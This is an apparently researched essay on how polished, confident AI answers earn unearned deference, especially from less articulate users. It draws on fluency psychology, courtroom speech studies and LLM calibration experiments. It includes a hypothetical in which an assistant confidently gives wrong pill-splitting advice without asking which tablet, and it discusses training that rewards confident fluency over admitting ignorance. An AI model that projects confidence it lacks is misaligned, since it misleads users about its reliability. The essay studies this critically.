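# Verbal Fluency as Unearned Authority: AI Assistants and Less Articulate Users

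## What does it mean for fluency to give an assistant unearned authority?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous body of text how to produce more of it. Their answers are usually grammatical, orderly and confident in tone, whether or not they are correct, and readers often take those qualities as a sign of knowledge. *Unearned authority* is the part of a person's deference to an assistant that comes from the wording of an answer rather than from evidence that the answer is reliable. This deference seems most worrying in people who struggle to put their own questions and doubts into words, although few researchers have tested those people directly.

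In a hypothetical case, a woman with high blood pressure finds her tablets hard to swallow. She types "pressure pill too big, can cut half??" and the assistant replies in four tidy sentences that she can split the tablet with a pill cutter and should take both halves with a full glass of water. The answer is wrong because hers are slow-release tablets, which patients must swallow whole. A broken one releases too much of the drug at once. She vaguely remembers a pharmacist warning her about something like this. She starts to type an objection but can't find the words, so she deletes it and cuts the tablet.

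The reply she read has high *verbal fluency*: the ease, polish and coherence with which a speaker or system produces language. *Processing fluency* is how easily a reader or listener takes in a message, and it depends as much on the reader as on the text. A paragraph that a nurse understands at a glance may take this woman several minutes, so a reply with high verbal fluency can still be hard for her to read. *Expressed confidence* is how sure the wording sounds. Her reply contained no *hedge*, a word or phrase that signals doubt; *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples. An answer can be polished but doubtful, as in "I am not certain, but many tablets of this type split safely", or confident but unpolished, as in "yeah cut it no problem". None of these qualities determines whether the answer is accurate, which depends on the tablet.

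### Deference, and when an assistant has earned it

*Deference* means adopting another's answer in place of one's own judgement. It is an action, not a feeling or an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats the closely related idea of reliance the same way, giving the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides to follow the advice anyway. Similarly, the woman with the tablets deferred to the assistant, though she may have trusted it very little.

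To measure deference as behaviour, researchers have to exclude cases where a person already agreed with the assistant before hearing its advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a decision, show them the advice, and ask again, counting only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ.

*Overreliance* is accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting its answer when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance more broadly, to include handing a decision to a system that should not have it. The narrow definition is easier to measure, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that it can count sensible behavior as overreliance. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times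 in 100 and the user has no way to tell which five answers are wrong. Accepting every answer is then sensible, yet the user has overrelied five times under the narrow definition. Overreliance in this sense depends on whether the accepted answer was wrong, while unearned authority depends on why the person accepted it, so either can occur without the other.

Authority is earned so far as the person deferring has evidence that the assistant is reliable on questions of that kind. Philosophers have worked this out mostly for human experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) draws on Linda Zagzebski's account, on which an expert has authority for you if you can rationally judge that they are more likely than you to reach the right conclusion. The paper's everyday contrast is a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. An owner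 who has watched it run late a few times learns to discount the prediction, but someone who asks an assistant about a blood-pressure tablet has no such easy way to check the answer.

What a layperson can go on instead is the subject of *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. The list there runs to the arguments that experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track record. Goldman also considers manner. A quick, smooth reply in a debate may hint that the speaker knows the material, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce the same smoothness without the knowledge, so Goldman rates it a poor guide. (Goldman's footnotes also mention Philip Kitcher's phrase "unearned authority", under which Goldman files degrees and accreditation. The usage here is narrower. A pharmacist's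 qualification is evidence of reliability, and deference on that basis is earned.)

### The argument from polish

The case against deferring to polish is short:

1. Deference is warranted so far as the cue that prompts it tracks reliability.
2. An assistant's polish varies little between its right answers and its wrong ones.
3. So deference that polish prompts is unwarranted, even when the answer happens to be right.

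The principle about cues has a simple mathematical form. By Bayes' rule, on noticing a cue a reader should update like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If the cue is as common among wrong answers as among right ones, the last fraction equals 1 and the reader's confidence should not change. Goldman uses this reasoning to argue against judging a claim by the number of experts who agree with it. A follower who would repeat the guru's view whether it was right or wrong adds no evidence for it, however reliable the guru is. Likewise, polish that accompanies every answer gives the reader no evidence that a particular answer is right.

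Whether an assistant's polish varies so little is an empirical question, and there is better evidence about hedging than about polish itself. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. Each model received every question twice, once complete and once with its key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters then scored the answers for correctness and hedging. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7% of answers) than when right (11.1%), so hedging carries some information, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. With these figures, the last fraction in the formula is 0.889/0.753, or about 1.18. About 56% of all attempted answers were right, compared with about 60% of those without a hedge, so the absence of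 a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

The incomplete questions matter more for someone who types "can cut half??". When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise answered. Their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but they hedged in only 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. Only 5.7% of attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. These were short trivia and exam questions, and the models were told to answer concisely. Results may differ with other models or in longer conversations.

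In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each hedge goes with a steady level of confidence inside the model, even if people would use the same word differently. They studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question repeatedly and counted how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged that figure over all the sentences containing a given hedge. The averages were fairly stable within one kind of task, but they shifted between tasks, and different hedges had similar averages.

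There is less evidence about polish itself. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) compared answers from four chatbots and found that poor writing was the least common fault and failure to ask about the patient's history the most common. The assistant in the tablet case made the latter mistake when it never asked which tablet. The rarity of poor writing makes the premise about polish plausible, but the paper did not test it by comparing the writing in right and wrong answers.

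There are also reasons to expect the premise to hold. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards those that score well. Raters like polished, complete replies and mark down admissions of ignorance, so the training favours confident fluency in general. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses Michael Spence's economics of signalling to describe what AI changes. A signal separates the competent from the incompetent only while it is harder for the incompetent to send. Writing well about medicine once took an education, so good writing was a rough sign that the writer had one. Once a machine can write expert testimony and fabrication equally well, good writing no longer helps readers tell them apart.

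It can sound harsh to conclude that deference to polish is unwarranted even when the answer is right. In an example of Goldman's, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You reasonably believe them. Then you open your eyes and find that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. If the next call is correct, that is luck, and the confident delivery gives you no reason to believe it. Similarly, if the woman's tablets had been an ordinary kind, the assistant's reply would have been true, but her reason for accepting it would have been no better.

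In the same example, you had done nothing foolish before you opened your eyes. People have spent their lives among speakers whose polish did carry some information, and a user who has no idea how an assistant produces its prose is like the listener with closed eyes. "Unwarranted" describes the link between the cue and the truth and doesn't imply that the user is to blame.

### "But it is usually right"

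A user might fairly reply that the assistant's good record is reason enough to follow it, however fluent it is. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the philosophers' version of this the track-record argument. On this view, if a source is reliably more accurate than you, you should replace your own reasoning with its verdicts, because any compromise, such as averaging the two, would make you less accurate than deferring completely. Schemmer and colleagues agree that when a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow whichever does better on average, the system or themselves.

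Some data supports the objector. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), people without specialist knowledge answered hard multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions. Overriding the model lowered their accuracy even though the models tested, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are old and weak by current standards.

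The objection is right about a lot, but it supports deferring to a track record. Users who judge by the prose would defer just as much to an assistant that wrote the same way and had a terrible record. And even a good record does not help a user tell which answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree. They distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 80 of them and the user on the other 20. A user who always defers gets 80 right. A user who defers on 80 questions chosen blindly gets about 68 right (80% of the assistant's 80, plus 20% of their own 20). A user who defers on exactly the right 80 gets all 100. The last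 two users have the same reliance level, so the whole difference between 68 and 100 is discrimination loss.

So the objector is right that always deferring is the best available policy for someone who really cannot tell the answers apart. But that policy yields at most 80 correct answers. The user accepts all 20 errors without knowing which they are, and one of them may concern a slow-release tablet. The assistant's track record also has to come from questions like the one being asked. The rise in errors that Sadi and colleagues measured suggests that accuracy on complete, well-formed questions is a poor guide to accuracy on fragments.

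Lange proposes deferring by default to systems that have proved reliable, except when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, errors seem to recur, a comparable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason the system probably did not consider. The pharmacist's warning gave the woman such a reason. Lange's rule would have helped her if she had been able to act on it even though she could not put it into words, for instance by ringing the pharmacy.

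### Calibration and discrimination

Most of the research on this subject distinguishes between trusting an assistant about the right amount and trusting it on the right occasions, and there are standard measures for both. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers held with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Both measures can apply to the model's confidence or to the reader's confidence in the model.

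The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a reader gives ten answers 90% confidence and another ten 60% confidence, and six in each group are right. The gap is 0.30 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

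Researchers mostly measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one. In the example, the AUC is 0.5 if ties count as half, because the answers the reader was 60% confident in were right just as often as those at 90%, so higher confidence did not indicate which answers were right.

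If the same reader instead rates all twenty answers 60% likely to be right, the calibration error falls to zero, because twelve of the twenty are right, but the AUC is still 0.5. This reader trusts the assistant because it is usually right. Their trust is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help them find the eight errors.

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge, from a model's ordinary explanation, how likely its answer was to be right. The readers' judgments separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the three models' internal confidence scores. The models contained fairly good information about which answers were right, but their default prose did not convey it. For comparison, the hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted had an AUC of 0.56.

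*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on simulating societies with language models, defines a "fluency fallacy" score as one minus the AUC of people's plausibility ratings. AUC is a good choice because, as the paper explains, people who rate bad outputs as highly plausible may just be generous raters. Their ratings of good outputs are needed for comparison, to show whether surface fluency has misled them.

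### Who counts as a less articulate user

A *less articulate user* is someone who has lasting or temporary difficulty putting questions, doubts or objections into words. This definition covers people in very different situations, and there is no good reason to assume that what holds for one group holds for the others.

Adults with low literacy have trouble with written language, though many speak perfectly well. A long, polished answer has high verbal fluency but may be hard for them to take in (low processing fluency), and it is not obvious whether this makes them defer more or less. Someone working in a second language may read and write well in their first. Their difficulty may disappear if they switch languages, or it may lie in judging tone, such as whether "you should be fine" is a promise or a hedge.

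Impairment covers several different conditions. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can leave knowledge and reasoning largely intact, whereas dementia can impair memory and judgement as well as language. Acute distress comes and goes. A person in a panic at two in the morning may be highly articulate by lunchtime, so researchers cannot recruit distressed users from a register as they might recruit people with aphasia. Many people also fit several of these descriptions at once.

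Findings from general samples may not hold for any of these users. Steyvers and colleagues recruited native English speakers living in the United States through an online research platform. That excluded second-language users, and a task of reading explanations on a screen is unlikely to attract many people who find reading hard. The readers' AUC of about 0.6 applies to people like those participants, and it could be too high or too low for a man with aphasia or a frightened parent.

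Trouble with words doesn't imply ignorance either. A nurse who trained abroad may write halting English and know more about medication than most people who write it well. The woman with the blood-pressure pills had the one fact that mattered. Her case also shows why these groups are hard to study. She may have come to believe the assistant, or she may have kept doubting it but given up saying so. An experiment that records only the final choice would count both as deference. A clearer statement of the assistant's uncertainty might help in the first case, but in the second she may mainly have needed an easier way to object.

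## Why do people take fluent, confident speech as a sign of knowledge?

People take fluent speech as a sign of knowledge partly because, among humans, the two often go together. A doctor who has treated high blood pressure for twenty years can usually explain it more smoothly than a neighbour who looked it up last night. A listener who treats fluency as some evidence of knowledge will therefore be right more often than one who ignores it.

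Some invented numbers show how much credit it deserves. Suppose experts write half the posts on a health forum. Experts write fluently 90% of the time and non-experts 30% of the time. Before reading a post, you should think it 50% likely that an expert wrote it. If the post turns out to be fluent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{expert}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{non-expert}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3}=3$$

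Odds of three to one are a probability of 75%. Suppose a system answers half its questions correctly and writes fluently 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The last fraction becomes 0.9/0.9, and a fluent answer is still only 50% likely to be right. Readers who keep their habit from the forum will be 75% sure it is right, which is 25 points too high. Real assistants may not be quite this uninformative. The ratio of about 1.18 from Sadi and colleagues' data on hedging would raise a 50% prior to 54%.

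Few people do this calculation. Psychologists have described three cues that might lead them to a similar judgement without it: how easy a statement is to take in, how confident the speaker sounds, and small features of speech such as "um" and "I guess". Nearly all of this research used human speakers or short printed statements, and almost none of it measured whether people changed a decision after hearing advice.

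### Easy statements feel true

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, observes that people readily notice whether something is easy or hard to process but are bad at telling why. In one experiment, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise itself to be harder, because they attributed the difficulty of reading to the exercise.

According to Schwarz, people who wonder whether a claim is true ask some of five questions: whether others believe it, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is much evidence for it, and whether its source is trustworthy. They can answer any of these by doing some work, such as looking up a survey or checking the speaker's qualifications, or they can go by how easy the claim is to process. Ease makes them more likely to answer yes to all five. These shortcuts rely on patterns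 that generally hold, since popular beliefs do become familiar and coherent stories are easier to follow than contradictory ones, but they can mislead people when the ease has some other cause.

To illustrate how people judge what others believe, Schwarz cites an experiment in which Weaver and colleagues showed participants a recording of a group discussion. Participants who heard an opinion only once estimated that 57% of people shared it. The estimate rose to 72% when three speakers voiced the opinion, and to 67% when one speaker said it three times. Someone who asks an assistant the same thing three times and gets the same reply may similarly overestimate how many people share that view, though the experiment tested only human speakers.

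The standard example of how people judge fit with existing knowledge is a trick question about how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark. People usually answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz warned participants that some questions would be faulty and told them to write "can't say" for those. Even so, 88% missed the error when the question was printed in a clear black font. Only 52% missed it in a grey, brush-like font, apparently because the effort of reading made the question feel less familiar.

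People also see more coherence in words that are easier to read, rating three words as more closely related when the print stands out more from the background. They are more likely to believe a claim if they can easily pronounce the name of the person who made it, and they put more trust in eBay sellers whose usernames are pronounceable.

Haddock and colleagues asked people to list arguments for their own opinion. People who had to list many ended up less confident in their opinion than people who had to list only a few. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding more arguments as a sign that few existed. When the experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on strange background music, the pattern reversed, and those who listed more arguments were more confident. By the same logic, a person who struggles to phrase an objection might conclude that the objection is weak. This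 is an inference, because the study's participants did not have language difficulties.

Schwarz reports evidence that knowledge often doesn't protect people from being misled by fluency. Fazio and colleagues found that people gave repeated statements higher truth ratings even when a separate test showed they knew the statements were false. The researchers' modelling suggested that people consulted what they knew only when something felt wrong. A smooth answer may therefore do harm by not prompting the reader to think of the pharmacist's warning.

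### How large is the effect of ease?

Repetition is the best-studied way to make a statement easier to process. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of 60 statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated. People's confidence that a statement was true rose with the number of times they had seen it, even when it was false.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies of this kind, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they call small. Here g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If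 ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated above about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect varied substantially between studies, depending partly on the type of statement and what people were doing when they first saw it.

The legibility of print has an even smaller effect. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in highly visible colours such as dark blue and red, and others were in paler ones such as yellow and light blue. Participants judged the more visible statements true more often, but the effect was only about d = 0.13 (d is on nearly the same scale as g). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average easy-to-read statement would seem truer than about 55% of the hard-to-read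 ones.

Schwarz describes the influence of print, rhyme and similar features as reliable and often sizeable, which now looks too strong. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies that tried to reproduce a 2008 finding about colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements any truer. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read print made no difference to their judgments either.

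The evidence that wording affects whether a statement seems true is also weak. *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements* (2019) repeated an experiment in which concretely worded statements had seemed truer than abstract ones. The new effects were 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, and both confidence intervals included zero. Results for pictures are mixed. In an experiment that Schwarz cites, a photograph of the singer Nick Cave made people more likely to accept the claim that he was alive and also the claim that he was dead. In two later experiments on nutrition claims, uninformative pictures had no significant effect.

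These failures matter more for AI assistants than the success of repetition does, because a user is usually reading an answer for the first time. Concrete wording is the closest of these manipulations to what makes a well-written paragraph easy to read, and it has almost no effect. Repetition may also do more than make a statement easier to process. Unkelbach and Rom, in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (2017), argue that a repeated statement seems truer because it connects with more material in memory, and more consistent material, and that the added ease is a by-product.

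Another reason for caution is that the repetition effect appears reliably only when people see easy and hard statements side by side, according to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*. An assistant that always writes smoothly doesn't provide this contrast, though users might do so themselves by comparing its reply with a clumsy forum post or with what they have just typed.

Researchers ran most of these experiments with trivia statements and convenience samples at Western universities. People differ even within samples like these. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* followed 543 people in Belgium and the UK over 33 days and found that repetition had a stable, near-zero effect on many of them and a large effect on relatively few. An average of 0.37 may therefore describe neither group.

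### Confident advisers

Listeners also judge a speaker's knowledge by how sure the speaker sounds. "It will definitely rise" can make a speaker seem better informed than "it may possibly rise", even though it is no easier to understand.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely various stocks were to go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought that this adviser knew more and, in the one experiment where they were asked about it, had been right more often.

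Price and Stone explain people's preference for confident advisers by a *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct calls. This assumption can be wrong. Suppose two advisers look at the same ten stocks. One gives each a 70% chance of rising, the other gives each 95%, and seven of them rise. Both advisers made seven correct calls, but the 70% adviser's numbers were exactly right, while the 95% adviser's were 25 points too high.

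In their third experiment, students with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thought, tended to favour the overconfident adviser more. So did students who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism. The finding is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that only people who can't or won't think hard rely on the heuristic.

Listeners do change their minds about a confident speaker when they catch the speaker in an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with witness testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants considered two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible than the unconfident one. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier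 that day, though only the confident one had been sure. After that, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue from two further experiments that people do more than follow a simple confidence heuristic. Listeners presume that confidence is a valid cue while they know nothing else about the speaker, but once they see how the speaker's confidence relates to accuracy, they judge by that instead. This is fairly sensible, but it requires listeners to learn when the speaker is wrong. The experimenters told participants about the witnesses' mistakes. A person who asks an assistant about medication has nobody to point out its errors, and errors that go unnoticed don't reduce the assistant's credibility.

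### Hedges and hesitation in the courtroom

The classic experiments on speech style grew out of courtroom recordings. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) drew on more than 150 hours of criminal trials that the researchers recorded in Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. Some witnesses hedged constantly ("I think", "sort of"), hesitated ("uh", "well"), used very polite forms, raised their pitch to turn statements into questions, and often used intensifiers such as "very" and "surely". Poor and uneducated witnesses spoke this way most, and women did so more than men. The researchers named the style *powerless* speech because speakers with little social power used it most. Well-educated professional men and expert witnesses of both sexes used few of these features.

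The researchers then had actors record a piece of real testimony given in the powerless style. The same actors also recorded a version that kept every fact but left out most of the powerless features. When asked how long the ambulance took, the powerless witness says "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", and the powerful witness says "Twenty minutes." Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of four tapes, with a male or female witness speaking in one of the two styles, and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

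| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

All the differences favour the powerful style, and all are statistically significant except the one for how convincing the woman was, which just misses the usual threshold. On average the gaps are wider for competence and intelligence than for truthfulness and trustworthiness, so the listeners took the style partly as a sign of honesty but more as a sign of ability. Lind and O'Barr also worked with Erickson and Johnson on the 1978 psychology paper that later researchers often cite for this effect.

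The tapes differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences affected listeners. The woman's powerless version had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers, compared with 2, 13 and none in the powerful version, and ran two minutes longer. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) focused on hedges and hesitations, again in a simulated trial, and found that speakers who used few of either came across as the most authoritative. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the effect of hedges on a speaker's authority depended on how expert the speaker was. Listeners may therefore interpret a hedge from a known specialist differently from the same hedge from a stranger.

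Burrell and Koper pooled later research in *The Efficacy of Powerful/Powerless Language on Attitudes and Source Credibility* (1998) and found that powerful speech made speakers more credible and more persuasive. There is less evidence on persuasion, because most experimenters asked what listeners thought of the speaker rather than whether they adopted the speaker's view.

In another experiment, Conley and colleagues compared witnesses who gave long, flowing answers with witnesses whose lawyer had to draw out each fact with a new question. Despite their legal training, law students rated the female witness's competence at 2.40 when her answers flowed and 0.18 when they came in fragments. Undergraduates showed a similar gap for the male witness (1.58 against −0.29), though not for the female one. Further analysis suggested that listeners were guessing at the lawyer's opinion, since a lawyer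 who lets a witness talk presumably thinks the witness is competent.

An assistant's typed answer contains no "um" or rising pitch and often has few hedges, so its default style is close to the powerful one, while the user's may be much closer to the powerless one. These experiments measured what listeners think of other people, so they don't show whether halting speakers also rate themselves lower.

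### Long words can backfire

Polish and ease do not always go together. Conley and colleagues noticed that some witnesses tried to use a grander style than they could manage. An assistant ambulance attendant, for example, said "seventy-two hours" instead of "three days" and said he was "not cognizant" of events he did not remember. The researchers describe the result as stilted and unnatural.

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether long words impress readers. In the first experiment, he replaced words in personal statements from graduate school applications with their longest equivalents in a thesaurus. The more complex the statements became, the less inclined readers were to admit the applicant. In another, readers of a simpler translation of a passage from Descartes judged its author more intelligent than readers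 of a more complex translation did. In a third, he replaced the long words in dissertation abstracts with short ones, and readers judged the authors more intelligent.

Oppenheimer attributed this to processing fluency. A fourth experiment supported his explanation by keeping the words the same and changing the font. Readers judged the author less intelligent when the font was hard to read. In the last experiment, some readers got a faint copy from a printer that was obviously low on toner. They could see that this wasn't the author's fault and overcorrected, rating the author as more intelligent than readers of the clear copy did.

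Swapping in thesaurus words also makes prose inaccurate and pretentious, so the first experiment alone doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of bad writing. The other experiments make bad writing a less likely explanation of the whole pattern, though all the participants were university students. If the answer about the blood-pressure tablets were hard to read, its low processing fluency would give the woman a reason to believe it less, but its confident tone and lack of hesitation would still give her reasons to believe it more. We can't tell from Oppenheimer's results which effect would be stronger.

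### Can people unlearn the habit?

If people trust statements that are easy to process because such statements have usually been true, they should stop trusting them when that changes. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* by varying whether easy statements tended to be true or false during a learning phase. When easy statements tended to be false, participants came to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Participants who had learned this from colour contrast also applied it to statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

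*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* found something similar in a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,947 participants. Repetition raised belief much less when most of the surrounding statements were false than when most were true. When most were false, the majority of participants showed no repetition effect, and some believed statements less after seeing them again.

So people can change this habit, but they need to experience it failing. Unkelbach's participants had a learning phase in which the usual link between ease and truth was reversed, and in the larger experiment most of the statements were false. An assistant that is usually right gives its user few errors to learn from, and the user has to recognise each one. The woman with the tablets, for example, may blame the heat if she feels faint that afternoon.

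## Does polished or confident wording make people believe an AI answer?

Wording can change how much people believe an AI answer. The clearest evidence is on explicit statements of how confident the AI is. Readers think an answer is less likely to be right when it begins "I am not sure". The evidence on general tone is mixed, and almost nobody has tested polish on its own.

To test whether wording affects belief, researchers need two versions of an answer that make the same claims and give the same reasons. This is hard to arrange when a language model writes both, because a model told to sound more certain may also give different reasons, and readers may respond to those rather than to the wording.

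### Stated confidence and length

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this question, with 301 native English speakers. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 (released in 2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini (2024), a small model that the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, answered short trivia questions.

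Of these participants, 122 read the models' default explanations. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUCs of about 0.6 mentioned earlier), and they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, but this explains little of the overestimate. PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and readers overestimated it about as much as they overestimated GPT-3.5.

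The other 179 participants read answers from models that had been told to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Those without an explanation were a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Participants believed "not sure" answers less than "somewhat sure" ones, and "somewhat sure" answers less than "sure" ones. For both comparisons, the Bayes factor was above 100 with every model, so the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording mattered than if it didn't. But responses varied between people. The average correlation between two participants' ratings across the nine styles was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia.

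These explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the prompt for the unsure version required the model to explain *why* it was not sure. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model correctly explained in the "sure" version that they end up with the same velocity. In a short "not sure" version, it argued that their velocities might differ and ended by naming another option as the correct answer. Readers of that version therefore had reasons besides tone to doubt the answer.

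In a further experiment with 81 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their own default explanations as if they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. In the published example, the three versions give nearly the same explanation and differ mainly in phrases like "I am not entirely sure, but I believe". The results were similar to the earlier ones, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the models giving different reasons.

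Participants were also more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident again when the explanation was long. The short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115. The added confidence was unearned, because the longer text didn't help participants find the errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Long explanations also contain more reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

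Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at this. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 and the rest had 0.579, a difference that chance could explain.

Other visible features of an answer, such as citations, may also make people more likely to believe it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users check AI answers in real conversations, cites earlier experimental evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

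### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to "I am not sure", an assistant could help them by using the phrase only when its answer is doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with a simple rule. Let $p$ be the model's internal confidence in its answer, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two thresholds:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

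For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.50 should begin "I am not sure", and one at 0.90 should begin "I am sure".

No participant used an assistant that followed this rule. The researchers had shown different participants different wordings of each answer, so some happened to see the wording that the rule would have chosen. The researchers compared only those participants' ratings with the ratings of default explanations.

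| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' calibration error, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers' calibration error, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Readers' AUC, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers' AUC, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Model's own AUC | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

Readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). Hedging every answer might have improved calibration by making readers less confident overall, but it would not have improved discrimination.

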